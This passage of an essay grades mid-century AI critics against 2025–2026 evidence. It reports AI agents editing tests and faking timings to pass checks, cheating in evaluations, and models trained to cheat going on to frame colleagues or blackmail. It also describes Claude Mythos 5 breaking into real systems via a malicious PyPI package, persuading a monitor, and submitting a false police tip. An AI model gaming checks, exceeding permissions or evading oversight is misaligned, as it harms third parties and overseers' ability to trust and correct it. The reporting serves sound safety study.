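Some of these claims are less impressive as predictions because Buchanan, an informed contemporary, conceded them. Lederberg likewise called the worry about eavesdropping "very real", though he pointed out that speech recognition might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. On these points, Weizenbaum's credit for foresight depends more on the remedies he proposed. Machine therapy was more divisive, since Colby and Sagan had welcomed it in print and McCarthy saw nothing wrong with it if it worked.

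## Do machines pursue the purposes people give them?

Wiener thought a learning machine might carry out its purpose in a way that ruined people, while Samuel attributed any intentions it seemed to have to its programmer. The best example either had was a program that played checkers. Developers now use rewards to train far more capable machines, and since 2025 researchers have measured how often these machines pursue high scores in ways nobody wanted.

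### Training by reward

Developers refine language models with reinforcement learning. They give a model tasks, score its attempts and adjust its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes three sources for the score: human judges, another AI model judging in their place or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic checker.

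Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two of them satisfy the checker. Each success earns 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. A common training method subtracts that average from every score, which leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It also rescales these numbers, then changes the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

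Suppose one of the two successful attempts solved the task and the other fooled the checker. Both get +0.75, so the algorithm strengthens both. Turing had written that a reward signal makes a machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to it, which in this case includes fooling the checker. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the stated measure without doing the intended task.

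### A coding agent that changes the tests

Programmers check their work with unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that checks whether a number is prime, and supplies tests for 2, 7, 9 and 15. The agent's function wrongly identifies 9 as prime, so one test fails. The agent can correct the function, edit the test to expect the wrong answer, or add a line that returns "not prime" whenever the input is 9. All three changes make every test pass and earn the same reward for passing tests, but after the second or third, the function may still identify 25 as prime.

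*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. The researchers altered the tests in two standard collections of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. One altered test required a program to treat 7 as not prime. No program that follows the instructions can pass such a test, so an agent that passes must have cheated. The researchers told the agents to prioritize the instructions over the tests and not to modify the tests.

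GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained puzzles with one wrong expected answer. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied tricks, such as recognising a particular test and treating it differently.

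On the puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time when the instructions were loose and the tests contradictory. When the researchers told it to stop and explain any faulty test, the rate fell to 1 per cent, although o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33 per cent of the time. On the real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time even under strict instructions. Letting it hand the problem to a person cut the rate to 9 per cent, but the same option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

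These rates do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday programming, because Zhong and colleagues left the agents no honest way to succeed. But they fit the bottle factory example well. Passing the tests stands in for working software, as the number of bottles stood in for a profitable business, and a system can raise the measure while what people care about stays the same or gets worse.

### Models that know what people meant

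METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives reason to doubt that today's models usually go wrong by taking instructions too literally, as the magic does in Wiener's fables. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested o3 on automatically scored software and research tasks. Asked to write a very fast program, o3 instead wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had already worked out. The code also interfered with the timing, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

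An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's broader set of tasks. On one task from a smaller set of research problems, it eventually cheated in every run METR generated. In the smaller set, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which METR thinks may have prompted it to cheat.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, adding instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR admits that the story was contrived enough for the model to recognize as made up. People who did METR's tasks could also earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

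Older cases were different. In one that METR mentions, a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The program had no general knowledge of races, so it could not infer what its designers wanted.

Wiener had blamed such failures on incomplete communication. He wrote that when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose, and one does not fully convey that purpose to the other, people must expect a poor result. In METR's experiment, o3 could report the user's purpose correctly. The incomplete communication happened earlier, in training, when developers expressed what they wanted as a score. The training algorithm understands nothing and strengthens exactly what the score rewards. Wiener's comparison to literal-minded magic therefore fits the training algorithm quite well but the resulting model poorly.

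Some cases still look like ordinary misunderstanding. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. All five models AISI tested sometimes tried to break the rules, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine mistake. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems and set off a security alert.

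METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, notes that at least 16 per cent of the apparently successful runs involved cheating on tasks that take people more than eight hours. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by secureainow, counts 44 incidents in the same report.

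The newest models from at least some companies cheat less than earlier ones. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched a tracker that tests each model in 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported the improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic and asked whether this was the end of reward hacking.

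It may be too early to say. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore wanted people to look harder for cheating if the blatant cases ever disappeared. It preferred that developers fix the faulty scoring code rather than punish the model for exploiting it.

### Goals that nobody put in

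In Wiener's examples, people put the purpose into the machine themselves. Developers instead train a language model with data and rewards, and then have to test it to discover what it tends to pursue.

METR notes in a footnote that a model gets no reward for a high score on METR's evaluations, because its training is over. If it cheats anyway, that is because of what it learned in training, when high scores did change its weights. The agent that went to the coin's old location was likewise pursuing a goal it had learned in training.

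Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every leading coding model tested searched for a finished solution to its task, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Each model tried 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each. The models could read files but not change them, and there were no solutions to find, because Gui had cut off the network and removed the later versions of the software that would have contained them. Some models searched only the project's history, while others went on to search the rest of the disk. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments whose builders had accidentally left solutions where models could find them.

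Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained models on example solutions to mathematical puzzles and found that cheating in 1 per cent of the examples was enough to teach the models to cheat. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which had been through more reinforcement learning.

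A habit of looking for answers is hardly the kind of goal that worries people. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a more troubling result, confirming a finding that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights, on 103 programming problems with wrong tests. They gave it hints about how to cheat and rewarded it for passing. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100 per cent of the time.

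Jose and Stastny also put the models into situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model is an assistant at a trading firm and can frame a human colleague for breaking securities law, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading program. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. Bad behaviour in these and other situations became more common as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did.

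Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with an addition to the instructions, which told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model learned to cheat as before, but in the other situations it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. (Golechha and colleagues, who also repeated the Anthropic work, found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so it is unclear how widely this works.)

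Nobody had rewarded the model for framing anyone. A few words of instruction made so much difference that the rewards alone could not have determined what it learned. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions comes to behave like the sort of character who cheats, and that permission to cheat prevents this.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. When questioned, the model's answers favoured reward hacking, even under challenge. But its stated values poorly predicted how further training would affect it. After it learned to cheat, its scores for bad behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

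There is much less evidence of such goals in models that people actually use. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety controls during internal use in order to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. *Reward Hacking*, which summarises the company's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, likewise mentions no sign of unexpected coherent goals. That model still cheated on 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when told not to.

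### Behaviour under test

All this evidence comes from observing models, which may behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested or graded, and did not always put this into words. The company's analysis of the model's internal workings also indicated that, while taking some reckless actions, Mythos 5 is aware that they are transgressive.

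Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1 per cent of the tasks it classifies as tests and 10 per cent of those it classifies as real work, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per cent. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its users will see a rate of 10 per cent. Even if the testers make no mistakes, running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the 1.9 per cent figure without correcting it.

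The size of the real gap is hard to judge. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than recent Claude models had, although one of Anthropic's own measurements suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being tested, and that reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever it doesn't write down. Awareness of a test also doesn't always lead to good behaviour. Gui found that some models recognised they were in a benchmark and still looked for the answers.

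### Did anyone foresee this?

Good assumed that people can simply give a machine an aim. Turing's child machine learns by reward, and its workings are opaque to its teacher. Such a machine could learn the wrong goal, but Turing did not consider this possibility.

Wiener came closer when he wrote in 1960 that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, and that makers may not know the "real tactical intentions" behind many of a machine's operations. But tactical intentions are means, and Wiener's machines still pursue the victory that people set as their goal. He also observed that the checkers programs used the same strategy throughout the game, which worked well while the board was full but became clumsy when few pieces were left. As with the agent and the coin, something a machine had learned stopped serving its purpose when conditions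 changed. Wiener treated this as a weakness in the endgame, for programmers to fix by letting the program work out a separate policy for that stage.

Turing's imitation game depends on a machine that deceives its examiner. He expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy would not give it away. But its programmers would have designed it to do this. None of the six critics suggested that a machine might learn by itself to behave differently when it is being tested.

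### Samuel's reply today

Several researchers who study reward hacking would agree with Samuel about where it comes from. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that the way developers train a model substantially shapes its behaviour. Gui calls the search for answers a "learned shortcut" rather than a sign of intelligence. The gap between two models on Gray Swan's tracker, 0.8 against 62.8 per cent, also suggests that companies' choices matter, although the models probably differ in other ways. Samuel was right that none of this has to be explained by machines having a will of their own.

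If his reply is only a statement about causes, it is still correct, but it gets no grade because it would be correct whatever a machine did. Burck made the same point about causes in 1964, writing that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". When a model that learned to cheat on programming tests goes on to frame a colleague, that behavior also follows from its data, its rewards and its training algorithm, all of which people supplied.

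To reassure his readers, Samuel needed the machine's apparent intentions to derive from its programmer's. Changing the tests might barely qualify, since the programmer asked for the tests to be passed, but framing a colleague does not. A developer who rewards passing tests does not intend that behavior and could not have deduced it from the training rules. Researchers discovered both the behavior and its partial remedy by experiment.

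Tracing bad behaviour to training choices therefore confirms only the part of Samuel's reply that was never in doubt, not the part that Wiener disputed. Unlike the 1960 reply, it helps developers find which choices to change, whether the faulty checker, the contaminated examples or the wording of the instructions. The falling rates could count to some extent in Samuel's favour if they last. But developers brought them down by treating the gap between the score and the purpose as a serious problem, which Wiener had urged and Samuel had thought largely unnecessary.

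### Grades

Wiener was right about misspecified objectives. His claim could have failed, since capable learning machines might have served people's real aim even when rewarded for a substitute. He also identified the right cause. The problem has appeared outside the laboratory, in METR's incidents and in smaller cases, such as one in which a developer quoted by Zhong and colleagues complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file". The damage so far is much less than a bankrupt factory, let alone a lost war.

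Samuel's reply did not address badly stated purposes, so whether Wiener's warning counts as a hit depends on his remedies. Keeping a person within reach is still good advice, as GPT-5's fall from 54 to 9 per cent shows. His proposal that an expert should supply the measure of success has worked less well, because developers use people's ratings and models have learned to persuade the raters.

None of the six critics predicted that machines would learn goals different from the ones people gave them. Wiener came closest when he predicted that makers would lose track of a machine's methods, but he did not predict that the machine would acquire different aims. Samuel was the most clearly wrong, because he considered the possibility and denied it.

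| Problem | Critic or respondent | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspecified objectives | Wiener | Hit | Identified the gap between the stated measure and the real aim, and proposed remedies |
| Misspecified objectives | Samuel | Miss | Dismissed Wiener's fears without addressing badly stated purposes |
| Wrong learned goals | Wiener | Miss | Foresaw hidden methods, but assumed that the goal would stay as people had set it |
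| Wrong learned goals | Turing and Good | Miss | Turing described training by reward and Good the need for the right aim, but neither foresaw that training could produce a wrong one |
| Wrong learned goals | Butler, Dreyfus and Weizenbaum | Miss | Did not raise it |
| Wrong learned goals | Samuel | Miss | Denied that a machine could have intentions that did not derive from its programmer's |

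## Can people understand and stop a machine in time?

A machine that cheats does little harm if somebody notices and stops it. Turing had mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, which seems to assume that people would know when those moments came. Wiener thought people might realize too late that they needed to stop the machine, and Weizenbaum thought nobody would be able to take responsibility for the results of a large enough system. Several incidents in 2026 tested these views.

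### Reading a model's reasons

Buchanan wanted programs to show their line of reasoning from problem to solution. Today's language models appear to do so. Before acting, a model usually writes a "chain of thought", which reads like a person thinking aloud, and developers study this text to find out why the model did something. But the text may omit or misstate what led to the action.

Anthropic ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a model had to attack a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models had internet access, although the instructions said there was none. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

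In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

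Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic more or less accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. On 9 September it revised that explanation and admitted that it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Meanwhile, the company's researchers had restarted the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence in front of it. If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have made it hold back. With stronger evidence, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real. When they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the events that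 led up to them, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company then simulated the scenario, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

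Researchers can therefore measure how often a model misbehaves, and which evidence affects this, without being able to explain why. Anthropic searched its training data and could not find a single root cause. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to have much the same difficulty explaining its behavior.

Researchers can also search a model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it works, for patterns that accompany a recognisable state. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes one such pattern, which Anthropic's researchers labelled "desperation", in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely in tests. Such a signal could be useful to developers because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

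But identifying one pattern falls far short of explaining a decision. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations, the results only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted.

The company also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Some of these monitors are AI systems that read a model's chain of thought afterward. They caught the other incidents but missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's argument that nothing around it was real convinced the monitor too. Buchanan had no reason to expect this weakness in his remedy. A language model's account of its reasoning is another output of the same network, so it can mislead whoever reads it.

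Samuel thought that the makers of a machine capable enough to be dangerous would understand it very well. Anthropic's first public explanation was wrong even though the company could inspect every weight in Mythos 5 and rerun the model at will.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out a month later, on 9 October. It describes much less serious behaviour, some of it on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies, and sorts it into four kinds:

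- Running commands on other people's servers. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and found a flaw in that code that let it run commands.
- Reaching restricted data. Mythos 5 found working access tokens, which are passwords for programs, in the settings file of a local government's property map, and used them to query the server behind the map. In another case it used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to search a database without paying the fee.
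- Using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool with which it fetched web pages.
- Submitting sensitive forms on real websites.

The case that drew the most attention was of the last kind, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes it. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

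One of the pages concerned an unsolved homicide and contained a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the site contained no description of the killer. The model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July without giving a name or contact details.

Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, or on 8 October by its own account. The police hadn't known about it until then. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they searched the site's records and found the tip marked as spam, so it had never reached an investigator. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

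Anthropic described most of the behaviours in the report as forms of "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. It thought the false tip was different because the model seemed only to be producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company added that further analysis might change its view, which was a sensible caveat given its experience with the July explanation.

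Wiener wrote in 1960 that human criticism of a machine may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". The Philadelphia case fits his warning almost exactly. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have misled the investigation for eleven weeks before anyone could correct it.

Wiener's explanation fits less well. He was thinking of machines that work too fast for people to follow, but a person can also fill in a short form within a minute or two, and the model's speed did not prevent anyone from reading the record the next morning. The greater difficulty is the number of records. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins like those of July, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000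 hours a year would need about 380 years to read them all.

A company can keep a complete record of what its models do without knowing what they did. Wiener partly anticipated this problem, since his general point was that people and machines operate on different time scales. Many machines working at an ordinary pace can produce more than a few people can read, just as one very fast machine can act before its operator can respond.

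But the delay was avoidable. Anthropic says it has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing. The test was fairly easy, because the builders already knew the cases, but it suggests that the company could have caught the tip in July if it had been looking for such things. The machine also did not cause the last nine or ten days of the delay, because by then people at Anthropic knew about the tip and were completing a technical review.

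Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure but thought it showed why independent verification was needed. The police depended on the company to search its own records and report what it found.

### Turning off the power

Anthropic was able to cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and there is no report of a model trying to prevent this. The cutoff was to last until Anthropic could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in the break-ins. In one of them, an internal research model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real, although it carried on in most of the reruns.

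The trouble was knowing when to use the switch. One of the break-ins, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so this one had been over for months by the time anyone knew about the break-in. Wiener's comparison with ataxia, in which the muscles work but the patient does not know where his legs are, fits this case well. The model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, because the test gave it no way to give up.

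Knowing when to stop a machine would not be enough if it resisted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls that models from several companies have acted to avoid being shut down in fictional test scenarios. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents got round real network restrictions. This example is more troubling than anything in Anthropic's October report because the restrictions themselves failed.

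Wiener wanted a person to be able to step in and stop the machine. Developers are now trying to use a second machine to stop the first, which he did not propose in his 1960 article. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviours in the July incidents. Such a monitor works at the speed of the model it watches and can read everything the model does, so it addresses the problems of both speed and volume. But people then have to understand the monitor as well. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's argument about the simulation shows that a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches.

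### From Vietnam to Minab

Weizenbaum's most serious example of decisions that nobody is accountable for was the selection of targets by computer systems in Vietnam, although he did not trace any individual strike.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a modern comparison. The American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

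Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the officer who approved the strike saw, or who ignored which warning.

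The reported causes do not all support Weizenbaum. Outdated intelligence can lead to deaths without any computer, since an officer with an old paper map could make the same mistake. If somebody ignored warnings, somebody else was able to give them, which is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody had any basis for challenging such systems. The third cause, over-reliance on AI, is what he feared. All three may have contributed, but the published evidence does not show how much each mattered.

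Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision also doesn't show how carefully anyone checks each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers shared the work around the clock, each would have almost half an hour per target, which might be enough to notice a school. Two officers would have less than three minutes. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. Amodei's statement would be true in all of these cases, including one in which the human did little more than click a button. Johnson and Kobler worried in 1962 about officers who would be only nominally in charge, which describes the problem better than Weizenbaum's claim that nobody is responsible.

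Many people might be responsible for Minab, including those who kept the intelligence, approved the strike, ignored warnings, or built or bought the software. Weizenbaum would be wrong about this case if an inquiry traced the decision to particular people and they bore the consequences. Almost nine months after the war began, no published inquiry had done so. But that is only weak evidence for him, because armed forces kept embarrassing findings secret long before they had computers.

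In the Philadelphia case, by contrast, nobody doubted whose machine had sent the tip once Anthropic had spoken up, and the police directed their complaint at the company. A machine's opacity does not by itself leave an institution without anyone to blame, and it helps a great deal if the machine's owner says publicly what it did.

### Patchworks and trained networks

Weizenbaum was right that people would come to rely on programs nobody understands, but today's models are opaque for a different reason. The programs he described were patchworks, and their programmers had at least understood the parts they wrote. Nobody ever had an equivalent understanding of a language model, because training set its weights.

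An organisation can make a patchwork system intelligible by rewriting it on the basis of an explicit theory, as with the programs Weizenbaum admired, or by keeping better records of what each part is for. Such records would not have explained Mythos 5's behaviour. But researchers can restart a model from the same point many times and change one piece of evidence at a time, as Anthropic did. Nobody could do that with the officials and programmers behind a targeting system in Vietnam.

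He also wrongly expected such programs to become almost impossible to change. Language models meet his conditions for becoming entrenched, because they are very large, rest on no explicit theory of the tasks they perform and have a great many users. Yet developers replace them within months. The January break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and by September Anthropic was testing Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which behaved better in the simulated attack. The data and habits around a model may last longer than the model does, as with the intelligence at Minab, which was out of date if the press reports are correct.

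When models are replaced often, explanations of them go out of date too. Mythos 5 already had a successor by the time Anthropic published its study of the model. The company had not examined the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth, partly because it had found the incident so recently and partly because the model involved was an early version of an older one, with a significantly different mix of training. Wiener had written that, to ward off disaster, people's understanding of their machines should develop "pari passu", or in step, with the machines' performance. His worry is more relevant to today's models than Weizenbaum's worry about programs that stay the same for too long.

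### Grades

Turing and Wiener both earn a hit for predicting opacity. Each said that the makers of a machine that learns would only partly understand how it works, and both were right that learning would be the cause. Samuel denied in print that makers of capable machines would be in that position. He was answering Wiener, but his denial also covers Turing's remark. Turing does not seem to have been troubled by the prospect, but hits depend on what a critic predicted, not on how worried he was.

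Loss of control is harder to grade. It has appeared in a weak form under the UN panel's broad definition, but none of Anthropic's incidents comes close to meeting the stricter definition, which covers only control that is extremely hard to regain. Wiener's warning gets a partial grade because people did find out too late that they needed to intervene, though more because of a lack of monitoring than because of the machines' speed. Turing and Good were writing about machines that far surpass people in general ability, so their warnings can't be graded yet. If those warnings come true, they will earn a partial grade at most, because neither man explained why such a machine would take control.

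| Problem | Critic or respondent | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opacity | Turing | Hit | Said that the teacher of a learning machine would not know what was going on inside it |
| Opacity | Wiener | Hit | Blamed learning, and saw that understanding might come too late to be useful |
| Opacity | Weizenbaum | Partial | Right that people would rely on programs nobody understands, but for a reason that does not apply to neural networks |
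| Opacity | Samuel | Miss | Expected the makers of a dangerous machine to understand it very well |
| Opacity | Butler, Good and Dreyfus | Miss | Did not raise it |
| Loss of control | Wiener | Partial | People learned too late when to intervene, but could still turn the machines off, and the harm was limited |
| Loss of control | Butler | Partial | Owners restricted misbehaving machines and kept using them, much as he expected, but had not become unable to give them up |
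| Loss of control | Turing and Good | Ungraded | Machines have not yet surpassed people in general |
| Loss of control | Weizenbaum | False alarm | Expected large programs without a theory to become almost impossible to change, but developers replace AI models within months |
| Loss of control | Samuel | Miss | Expected people's control to grow along with their understanding |
| Loss of control | Dreyfus | Miss | Did not raise it |
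| Delegation without responsibility | Weizenbaum | Partial | Armed forces do use AI to help select targets, but the evidence on Minab does not show that his cause was at work |
| Delegation without responsibility | Wiener | Partial | Expected people to use machines to escape blame; nobody has shown that this was the motive in Iran |
| Delegation without responsibility | Butler, Turing, Good and Dreyfus | Miss | Did not raise it |

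## Was there a limit to what computers could do?

Turing and Good warned about machines that surpass people in general ability, and no such machine exists yet. Dreyfus thought no digital computer could become one. Because these views contradict each other, both can be judged against what computers have done since 1965, when they did it and by what method.

### Four fields, sixty years later

In 1965 Dreyfus argued that AI had stalled in four fields. Computers have since broken through in all of them:

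| Field | Breakthrough | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov | Search, with hand-written criteria for judging positions |
| Games | 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players | Neural networks combined with search |
| Problem solving | 1996: a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s | Hand-written rules |
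| Problem solving | 2026: AI systems proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics | Language models, with programs that check proofs |
| Translation | 2016: Google began to move its translation service to neural networks | Neural networks |
| Pattern recognition | 1976: Ray Kurzweil introduced a machine that read print in most ordinary typefaces | Mostly hand-designed features |
| Pattern recognition | 2015: Microsoft's networks sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with fewer errors than a trained person | Neural networks |

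Chess is a difficult case for Dreyfus. He had written that programs must discard some lines of play to save time, so "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", but he conceded that in chess this was only a practical objection. Faster chips removed it, as Papert had suggested they might. Deep Blue relied on "counting out", examining about 200 million positions a second without anything like a human player's sense of where to look.

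Go supports Dreyfus's case better, because it has too many possible moves for that approach. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and then searched among them. *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides (Wollowski, 2024), compares Dreyfus's paper with modern neural networks passage by passage. Wollowski points out that AlphaGo's successors seem to attend to the whole board and produce a list of moves worth considering, much as good chess players do in Dreyfus's account. These programs still examine far more positions than an expert does.

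In May 2024 Wollowski thought that neural networks outperformed people in all four fields except problem solving, but that exception did not last long. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

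These proofs also refute a much more recent claim about the limits of neural networks. Zhang (2022) wrote in *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* that neural networks could not genuinely reach human-like intelligence because they lack a logical structure. Dreyfus had thought nearly the opposite, that computers were good at logic and would fail at everything else.

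Dreyfus recommended a partnership in which a person finds the promising idea and a computer works through the details. White (2018), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, asks whether Dreyfus would give researchers similar advice today. Computer-checked proofs can still divide the work this way, but a neural network can now find the idea instead of a person, while a program that follows explicit rules checks every step.

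There is no single date when computers began to translate well, because quality rose gradually and still varies between languages. A fairer test is the sentence Dreyfus borrowed from Bar-Hillel, "The box was in the pen". Bar-Hillel had claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that the pen was a playpen. Researchers later built the Winograd Schema Challenge from similar sentences, in which the reader needs everyday knowledge to tell what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90 per cent of them right.

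### Mugs, books and chains

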